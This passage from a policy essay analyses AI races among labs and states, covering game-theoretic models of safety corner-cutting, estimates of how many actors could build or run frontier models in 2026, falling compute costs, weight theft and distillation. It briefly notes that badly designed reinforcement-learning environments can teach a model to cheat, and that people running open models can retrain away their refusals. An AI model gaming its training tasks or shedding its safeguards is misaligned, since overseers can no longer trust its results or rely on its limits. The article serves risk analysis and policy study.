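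The argument depends on his assumptions about the machine. He also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilization each year, which by his method is equivalent to 50,000 biologists. Adding it to 3,000 people would cut civilization's median survival time from 231 years to about 13, a larger reduction than the software causes. He argues that 50,000 capable people will probably exist before such a machine does. That was easier to believe in 2021 than it is now, and on Righetti's much lower estimate of the danger from each person, even a million capable people would pose less risk than that one machine.

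## An AI race with many teams

So far, we have assumed that the risk from each actor doesn't depend on how many others there are. In a race, that risk can rise with the number of teams, because teams that fear losing have a reason to cut corners on safety. Unlike the well-meaning actors in the unilateralist's curse, they don't have to misjudge anything to cause harm. Each team can know exactly how dangerous its project is and go ahead anyway, because a more careful team would probably finish second.

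In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman present a short mathematical model of an AI race with many teams. The model also fits any other race in which the winner gains a great deal and a disaster would hurt everyone. Several later models build on it directly.

### The rules of the race

N teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Five quantities describe the race:

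- Capability, x, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Safety, s, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- A team's score is x − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and the disaster hits every team equally.
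- Enmity, e, is how much the teams mind losing to one another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e = 0, it doesn't care who wins. If e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ = 1, the weakest possible team can match a fully careful team of the highest capability by dropping every precaution. If µ = 4, doing so closes only a quarter of the gap.

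Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs fixed. Teams could reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all N teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/N. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

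Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se, so the team gains εse/µ. But if it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more dangerous. That costs it ε times its chance of winning, or ε/N. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/N, so s = µ/(eN)

If µ/(eN) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety, so the risk of disaster is zero when N is at most µ/e. For larger N, the risk is 1 − µ/(eN).

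As the number of teams grows, each team expects its own carelessness to matter less often, but the advantage it gets from a small cut in safety stays the same. A team in a field of ten expects its carelessness to matter one time in ten, and gets as large an advantage from the cut as it would in a field of two.

| Teams (N) | Risk if µ = 1, e = 1 | Risk if µ = 4, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
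| 5 | 80% | 0 |
| 8 | 88% | 0 |
| 9 | 89% | 11% |
| 10 | 90% | 20% |
| 16 | 94% | 50% |

When skill matters little and the teams are bitter rivals, two teams already create a 50% risk, and a ninth adds little to it. If skill matters more and the rivalry is milder, a race among eight teams is safe but a ninth makes it dangerous, so a nonproliferation regime would only need to hold the number at eight.

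### What the teams know about each other

Teams usually know something about their own ability. If each of N teams knows its own capability x but not the others', its safety level in equilibrium is x/(eN − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk. With five teams and µ = e = 1, even the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of only 20%.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, written Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile when s is Δ/e or less, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken. The leader's lead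 averages µ/(N + 1), so it tends to shrink as the number of teams, N, grows.

| Teams (N) | µ = 1, e = 1: nobody knows | µ = 1, e = 1: private or public knowledge | µ = 6, e = 0.5: nobody knows | µ = 6, e = 0.5: private knowledge | µ = 6, e = 0.5: public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0 | 2.1% | 8% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 0 | 0.5% | 19% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 0 | 3.8% | 33% |
| 20 | 95% | 95% | 40% | 46% | 52% |

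In every row, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength. Knowing more makes the race more dangerous because some teams learn that they are weak, or that a rival is close behind.

The rule that more teams mean more danger has one exception. With private knowledge and µ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as teams are added. But more rivals also lead each team to choose less safety, and by ten teams the risk is higher than with two.

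### If the losers build too

In the race, only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. More teams therefore raise the probability that this one AI causes a catastrophe, rather than adding more chances of one as they do in the basic relation.

If the other teams can still build their own AI after the first success, both effects apply. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, nine teams each accept an 11% risk. If all nine build with the same precautions and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 65%. To reduce that chance to 1%, a nonproliferation regime could miss only one in 100 catastrophic projects. With 16 teams, each accepts a 50% risk and the regime could miss only one in 800, so less than doubling the number of teams cuts the share of catastrophic projects it can miss by a factor of eight.

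Losing teams might become more careful once there was nothing left to win, which would make 65% too high. But teams may also choose differently from the start if they know that everyone's precautions will count. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this for two states. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, a state that cuts its own safety lowers overall safety by only half as much as it would if only the winner's precautions counted, so each state cuts further. With µ = e = 1 and no knowledge of capability, each state would choose 25% safety instead of 50%.

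### Minimum standards, mergers and lower enmity

Suppose a regime requires every team to keep its safety at 99% or above. If they all obey, the risk is 1% whether there are two teams or a hundred, but the number of teams still affects how tempting it is to cheat. The table assumes that µ = e = 1 and that teams don't know anyone's capability. It compares the value to a team of obeying with the value of secretly choosing the safety level that suits it best. The last column gives the share of cheating teams that inspectors must catch in time to make cheating unprofitable, assuming that teams they catch are out of the race.

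| Teams (N) | Value of obeying | Value of cheating | Share of cheats inspectors must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.538 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.198 | 0.353 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.297 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 96% |

With ten teams, a team that cheats does best by cutting its safety from 99% to about 55%, which raises its chance of winning from 10% to 55%. If nobody notices, this one team increases the risk of disaster from 1% to about 25%. Catching two cheats in three is still much easier than achieving the coverage that the basic relation often requires. This detection rate is enough to deter these teams because they want to win and survive, but it would not deter a malicious group.

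Mergers reduce N, the number of teams. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk depends on the product of N and e, the enmity between teams, so halving the number of teams lowers the risk as much as halving the enmity. With ten teams and µ = e = 1, either change lowers the risk from 90% to 80%, and both together lower it to 60%. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, merging two of nine teams lowers the risk from 11% to zero.

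Which teams merge also matters. Suppose five teams know each other's capabilities, with µ = e = 1 and a risk of 83%. If the two strongest merge and keep the capability of the better one, their average lead over the next team doubles and the risk falls to 67%. If the two weakest merge instead, the risk doesn't change. In the exceptional case with private knowledge and µ = 6, going from five teams to two would quadruple the risk. Armstrong and colleagues say that splitting teams up could then help in principle, but the new teams would have to forget how capable the others were.

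Firms could also reduce enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profits. For five teams with µ = 1 and no knowledge of capability, lowering e from 1 to 0.2 eliminates the risk. It also raises the race's expected value to each team from 0.04 to 0.84, so the teams have good reason to make the deal before they know who will win, though the winner might have much less reason to honour it afterwards.

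There is little evidence about how large e is. Currie's draft thesis *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) suggests 0.2 to 0.3, arguing that the losers of the Second World War fared fairly well afterwards. By 1980 Japan's output per person was about 77% of America's. If e were 0.25 and µ were 1, four teams could race safely and five would run a 20% risk. But one war is weak evidence, and the leaders who decide whether to race may care more about who holds power than about income per person.

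### When a small lead does not settle the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of a race between two states, luck also plays a part, and it matters less when a parameter they call decisiveness, m, is higher. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 65% of the time when m = 6 and 99.8% of the time when m = 60. Lower decisiveness generally makes a race safer, because giving up some safety raises a state's chance of winning by less, and if luck decides everything, neither state gives up any safety.

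Luck also changes the finding about information. With two states and strong enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is very decisive. In the paper's main example, the switch comes at m = 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, since many rivals will learn that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile.

Not knowing a rival's progress can speed up a race, as it did with long-range missiles in the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missile output, and in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Inspectors who check on AI projects would also reveal who is ahead, which could calm a race with a clear leader but speed up a close one.

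Teams that are behind may be especially dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a fairly capable state trailing a bitter rival will gamble on a risky version of the technology. The shared risk falls if that state catches up. They also find that when a technology is made safer, states can respond by using riskier versions of it, partly or wholly cancelling the safety gain.

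Experiments support the point about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were losing chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponents' last moves. An evolutionary model, in which players copy strategies that do well, reproduced these patterns with only a few simple strategies.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a similar two-player game by Domingos and Han to more companies. In each round, a company either moves one step and pays for safety, or moves one and a half steps and adds to its own risk of a setback. Nobody knows when the race will end. People and advanced language models both played the game. People's behaviour varied more, while the models tended towards extreme strategies. Because a careless company risks mainly its own progress, the game tests how tempted players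 are to cut corners, but not how willing they are to endanger everyone else.

### Companies that choose how fast to go

Most of these models have only two players, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows for more. Each AI company decides what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Faster research gives it a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research before the most dangerous systems arrive.

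A company slows down until another month of delay would remove too little danger to be worthwhile. With two companies, each accepts an extra month only if it removes about 5% a month of hazard, a measure of accumulated danger. This threshold rises to 8.3% with three companies and 10.6% with four, because each company counts only the part of the danger that it would suffer itself and has more rivals from whom it could take the prize.

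| Companies | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |
| 3, under a binding common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The 75% for three companies is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan fitted the model to produce that figure for three racing companies, and the other rows follow from that choice. If the figure were 25%, a common rule would lower it to about 4%.

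Gan holds the total danger at any given speed fixed, however many companies there are, so the table shows only how competition changes their behaviour. Gan also tries assuming that each additional company adds its own danger. Companies may then spend less on capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case from one company to five. This matches the result of Armstrong and colleagues' race if the losers build too.

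In Gan's model, if a regime made all three companies use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, they would use the rest for capability research, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%. A minimum standard in Armstrong and colleagues' model works better because it directly sets the chance of disaster. Regulators can measure the share of computing power used for safety much more easily than the chance of disaster, but a company can offset a higher safety share by going faster.

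Voluntary restraint also achieves little. If one of the three companies slowed to the speed of the common rule, the others would slow only a little, and the risk would still be 57%. In September 2026, five leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds little evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

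If all companies published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow down as much as under a common rule. But publication would also let many more people build dangerous AI, including foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. It would therefore be a poor policy for a regime trying to keep N small.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different model. In it, the industry has a fixed amount of resources, and the more firms share it, the more of it goes to speed. They also find that above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not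 it had joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

This critical number affects which policies help. Extra resources always bring the technology sooner. In an industry with few firms, they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety, so restricting resources there could make it less safe. Dziuda favours limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain. A publicly funded project that put safety first could also make private firms more cautious.

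Some economists think competition can improve safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on AI models have to pay for safety problems, so they want safer models, and competition among them generally increases investment in safety. That may be true of ordinary faults, but the analysis leaves out catastrophic risk. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes, but this benefit depends on everyone surviving those mistakes.

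### One team that will not stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that push a technology forward until they decide to stop. Each step raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both, while stopping lets them keep the profits they already have. If the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop, provided the other does too.

When two firms can see each other perfectly, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. The argument also works with many firms. The last firm still going would prefer to stop, so the one before it can safely stop, and so on back to the first. If monitoring were perfect and every firm were rational, adding more firms would not make this limit less secure.

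Matters change if news of a stop travels slowly, or if a rival might be the kind of firm that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find three possibilities, depending on how much the firms trust each other:

- With low trust, both firms always race until disaster strikes.
- With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and either outcome is stable.
- With high trust, an endless race between two rational firms becomes unlikely. Doubling the odds that a rival is rational cuts the chance of one to roughly a quarter.

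The number of firms should matter a lot, although Fudenberg and Koh analyse only the case of two. Suppose each rival has a 5% chance of being a firm that never stops. A firm with one rival then faces a 5% chance that the race will continue whatever it does. With four rivals the chance is 19%, with nine it is 37%, and with 19 it is 62%. A level of trust that is high enough for two firms could easily be too low for ten. A regime could help by stopping any firm that would never stop by itself, or by reassuring the others that it can do so.

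Faster monitoring does not always help. A firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened. An early stop becomes possible again only if monitoring improves further.

### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

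Many people assume that no government would stop while another might continue. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes this assumption, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, described a similar problem in January 2026, when he said he would prefer everyone to slow down but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

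*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason for pessimism. If a catastrophe would be equally bad for a state no matter who caused it, the size of the catastrophe would not affect the state's decision about whether to move first. Even the threat of extinction would not slow the race, and having more than two players would not change this.

By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, finds that self-interest can favour a pause. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, theirs allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race. A safe victory has a payoff of 1 and losing control of the AI has a payoff of −C, where C can be greater than 1. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while pausing carries none.

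A simplified version shows why the two papers disagree. Suppose the states are equally capable, losing is worth 0, and a state that races alone is certain to finish first. If all the others pause, joining them gives a state a 1/N chance of winning safely. Racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is therefore better if

C > (0.85 − 1/N) / 0.15

With two states, C has to be above 2.3, meaning that losing control must seem more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. The threshold rises to 4.3 with five states and 5 with ten. It never exceeds about 5.7, because a state's small chance of winning during a pause can't fall below zero.

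But if even one other state races, the 15% risk exists whatever the first state does. C then doesn't affect its choice, and it does better by racing because that gives it a chance of winning. So the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe can keep states in a moratorium once all have joined, but can't get one started while any state is still racing. Extinction would surely be more than 5.7 times as bad as victory is good, so in this version the main obstacle is mistrust.

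Real states are not equal, and their differences can make a joint pause easier or harder. In the full model, which has two states, the temptation to race is greatest when neither is ahead. If one state has a clear lead and pauses, the other may still race if it sees a small chance of overtaking. A smaller prize for winning makes a joint pause easier. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither state can be sure that racing would succeed.

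Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. They cite warnings from leading researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. This evidence shows public concern, but not how a government would weigh the danger against a rival's victory.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the race between the superpowers is as fierce as American politicians suggest. They think China does not yet seem determined to build superintelligence first. If they are right, an American sprint to build it could start a race. They recommend that the United States improve safety both on its own and with China.

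Waiting could make a pause harder to reach. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms choosing how fast to develop a technology that becomes dangerous once it gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Equally advanced firms can agree to pause when they are only slightly past that point, but they race if they are far past it. A race remains possible even if safety research advances almost as quickly as the technology.

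## How many can build frontier AI in 2026 and how fast the number grows

Race models take the number of teams as given, but in the real AI race at the end of 2026, that number depends on what a team has to be able to do. About three developers can train the most capable models. Perhaps ten others can train models as good as those the leaders had three to seven months earlier. Whenever one of those ten publishes a model, anyone with a small cluster of suitable chips can run it.

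### Developers at the frontier

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored the same as Claude Fable 5.1, a slightly weaker Anthropic model, and brought Google the closest it had been to the lead since February. That puts three companies at or near the frontier.

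Public scores leave out unreleased models. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. His post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), includes charts with three unreleased models. According to a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the newest of the three scores 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. OpenAI also has an unreleased model that is stronger than its public ones. A public ranking could therefore show three developers almost level when one of them is well ahead.

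The ranking also covers only companies that have already built such a model, but any actor that could build one counts as capable. In an older review of very large training runs, Epoch AI named seven companies known to have enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Of these, only Google and OpenAI are in the leading group today, and Anthropic, which is also in that group, was not on the list, so a count of chip owners is a poor guide to who will lead. Neither the ranking nor a count of chip owners would reveal a secret government project.

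### Developers a few months behind

About half of the developers just behind the frontier are Chinese companies, which mostly make open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter the models.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier range from about three months to seven. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the days between a frontier model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A Mozilla report put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that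 GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cybersecurity test results of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Test scores may overstate the followers' abilities, because developers can train for well-known tests. But the followers' newer models are also useful in practice. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic most of its money. They say nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the celebrated open model released in January 2025, for valuable work.

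If a dangerous capability first appeared in a public model today, these developers would probably match it between March and July 2027. They might take longer to match one found only in an unreleased model, since the leaders' private models are ahead of their public ones.

The count of ten developers is rough. It includes Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Amazon and the five companies on Epoch AI's list that are not in the lead, plus a couple of other Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some of them may be more than seven months behind, and some smaller companies may belong in the group.

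### Everyone who can run a published model

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits in the memory of thirteen 80-gigabyte chips. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost $26 an hour.

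Nobody knows how many people could do this, but demand for open models is large. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, one of several companies that run them for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. That is twice the volume OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. A hosting company can watch for misuse, but no company is watching when a person runs a model on private chips, and that person can retrain the model to answer requests its makers taught it to refuse.

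Making a published model more capable is harder than removing its safeguards, but anyone who tries starts with the most expensive step, pretraining, already done. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost identical pretraining loss, according to 机器之心, yet o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o scores 127. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI had excellent researchers and a lot of computing power for that stage, so probably only a small fraction of the people who can run an open model could improve one as much.

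The table applies the basic relation to the three levels, with a tolerated risk of 0.1% a year. It assumes each developer carries a risk of 0.1% a year, and a million people can run a published model, each with a one-in-100-million chance of using it to cause a catastrophe. Righetti's estimates imply a similar chance for an AI-assisted epidemic. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Who counts as capable | N | Yearly risk without controls | Coverage needed |
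|---|---|---|---|
| Developers at the frontier | 3 | 0.3% | 67% |
| Those and the developers just behind | 13 | 1.3% | 92% |
| People able to run a published model | 1,000,000 | 1% | 90% |

The second and third rows need almost the same coverage, but achieving it would be much harder in the third. Inspectors can visit thirteen companies, but covering a million people would require monitoring chips, laboratory supplies or the people themselves.

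### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that more actors can reach any given level of capability over time because training gets cheaper. Chips do more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations to produce an equally good model. The price of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

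In a longer version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write this as a formula. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget of f_h(i) operations, where f_h stands for the quality of the hardware. The algorithms, f_a, turn that budget into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve over time, the investment needed for a fixed level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it. This is the access effect. A fixed investment also buys better performance, which is the performance effect.

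Since everyone benefits from the performance effect, the biggest spenders usually stay ahead. They reach a new capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets, then small groups and individuals. N therefore depends on the level of capability. The number of developers at the frontier can stay at three for years while the number able to build last year's best model rises quickly.

The leaders also keep spending more. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If algorithms improve sixfold in a year and a leader's training budget grows fourfold, the leader can train with the equivalent of 24 times as much compute. A rival with a flat budget gains only sixfold, so it falls further behind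 the leader even as it overtakes the leader's older models.

A lead in AI gives little protection against a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level. A model good enough to guide a beginner through making a virus stays dangerous when somebody else trains a better one. The better model might help defenders, but Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities favour the attacker.

They also describe two cases in which the leaders would not give early warning. Developers may overlook a dangerous capability in their model, so that it is found only after many people have access. And some specialised models need so little compute that a small laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous one. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as many operations to train as GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from the same year.

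### How fast training is getting cheaper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer would need only a sixth of the compute to train an equally capable model a year later. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. Over two years, the low figure would cut the compute needed to 1/9 and the high figure to 1/3,600.

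The estimates vary so much partly because developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI compares models' capabilities with the compute used to train them, and attributes to better software any progress that the added compute doesn't account for. Errors in the compute estimates therefore lead to errors in the estimates of software progress.

Anthropic now says outsiders have typically overestimated its training compute. In his December post, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed the same and said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their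 data.

If outsiders overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, their estimates of yearly algorithmic progress would still be right. But if they overestimated compute by a larger factor for recent models than for older ones, they credited compute with gains that came from algorithms, and algorithms have improved faster than they estimated.

The news alarmed some people who had hoped to slow the spread of AI by controlling large computers. One of them, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026), noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" means the largest Claude models could have used more. He suggested that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. Even if he is right, a sixfold yearly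 gain in efficiency would cut that to about 1.7 × 10^25 by the end of 2027.

The cost of using a model is falling even faster than Ho and colleagues' estimate for training. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as faster than for any other transformative technology. Cheaper use lets someone who already has a model run it for longer or run many copies, which could increase the harm that each person at the third level can do, but it does not enable anyone to train a frontier model.

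### How many people could pay

Wealth statistics give some idea of how N might grow as costs fall. In his 2021 paper on superintelligence, Sotos counted about two dozen people and families with at least $50 billion, 228 with at least $10 billion and 2,755 with at least $1 billion. He was asking who could pay for an engineered plague, but the figures apply to any expensive project.

When a project's cost falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, 12 times as many people can pay for it. The number who can pay is therefore proportional to cost^−1.08, since 10^1.08 is about 12. A sixfold fall in cost then multiplies the number by 6^1.08, or about seven. The table starts with a project that costs $10 billion.

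| Yearly fall in cost | Able to pay at the start | Able to pay after one year | Time until 2,755 can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 228 | 750 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 228 | 1,600 | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 228 | 19,000 | 7 months |

The 19,000 is the least certain figure, because it comes from extending the slope to fortunes well below $1 billion. The table also doesn't account for chips getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance per dollar of chips used for AI has doubled about every two years. Together with a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms, that would cut the cost about 8.5-fold a year, and ten times as many people could pay.

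If the number of capable actors (N) grows sevenfold a year while the per-actor risk and the tolerated risk stay the same, the leak rate a regime can allow falls to a seventh of its previous level each year. A regime that needed 90% coverage at the start would need 98.6% after one year and 99.8% after two, and few inspectorates improve that quickly.

### What money does not buy

Only about three developers are at the frontier, far fewer than the number of actors that could pay for a training run. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. Extending Sotos's figures down to that price suggests that about 23,000 people could afford it, and many companies and governments could too.

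One reason is that the final training run is a small part of the cost. Anthropic is spending on computing and infrastructure at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, which would pay for nearly 300 such runs. By Sotos's count, only a few dozen people have that much money. Some of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers, but much of the compute goes to experiments, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

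Skill is also scarce. Pilz and colleagues describe large training runs as a difficult engineering problem that requires talented researchers, and Barnett notes that relatively few people can meaningfully advance the frontier. Much of what they know is secret. When the AI evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has a commercial reason to say this, but it presumably would not have withheld the information if its rivals already had it.

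A newcomer would need suitable data as well. Internet text is fairly easy to collect, but Anthropic also runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with a way to score the results. These take time to build and check, and a badly designed one can teach a model to cheat.

Chips are the easiest of these obstacles for a government to control. A few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But a small leak can be enough to supply a frontier developer. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 to $60,000 per chip, including its share of a server, that would be 50,000 to 100,000 chips. On Barnett's figures, a single developer with all of them could train a frontier model.

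These barriers could weaken. Barnett describes research into distributed training, which spreads one training run over many small clusters and would make a hidden project harder to find. AI systems that can do AI research would be a larger change, because a newcomer could use copies of a model in place of scarce experts. If someone published such a model, the shortage of experts would be much less of a barrier to building frontier AI.

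### Sudden jumps

Falling costs increase N gradually, but four other routes can increase it within days. The first is publishing a model's weights, which immediately lets everyone with suitable hardware run the model. Pilz and colleagues call this irreversible because the company can't recall the copies, whereas it can block users or correct faults when the model runs only on its own computers.

Actors can also get a frontier model by stealing its weights. One terabyte fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second could carry it in a little over two hours. Barnett adds that training creates many copies, because the weights sit on many chips at once and engineers regularly save them. A thief who keeps the weights private may add only one actor to N, though that actor has skipped years of work. But no government can be sure that the thief has not passed them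 on. According to Barnett, even proving that a developer has deleted its own model is an unsolved problem. On 30 November Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks and put more effort into protecting its weights and into alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended.

A developer can also copy a leading model through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training another model to give similar answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the copier avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. Every company that sells access to its model takes this risk, and securing the weights does not prevent it.

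Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may help explain why the followers are so close. If a developer had a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods, a sixfold yearly gain would let it match today's best model in about 15 months. The open-weight developers take three to seven months. They may have more than a tenth of the leader's compute, or methods that improve faster, but some may also be distilling the leaders' models.

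Finally, employees leave and take their knowledge with them. If a year of improvements cuts the compute needed for training to a sixth, a researcher who brought a rival a year's worth of unpublished improvements would cut the rival's needs by the same factor. A departure usually strengthens one developer at a time, and the departing expert still needs chips and colleagues. But contracts and secrecy rules only slow the spread of ideas.

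### One developer can decide for everyone

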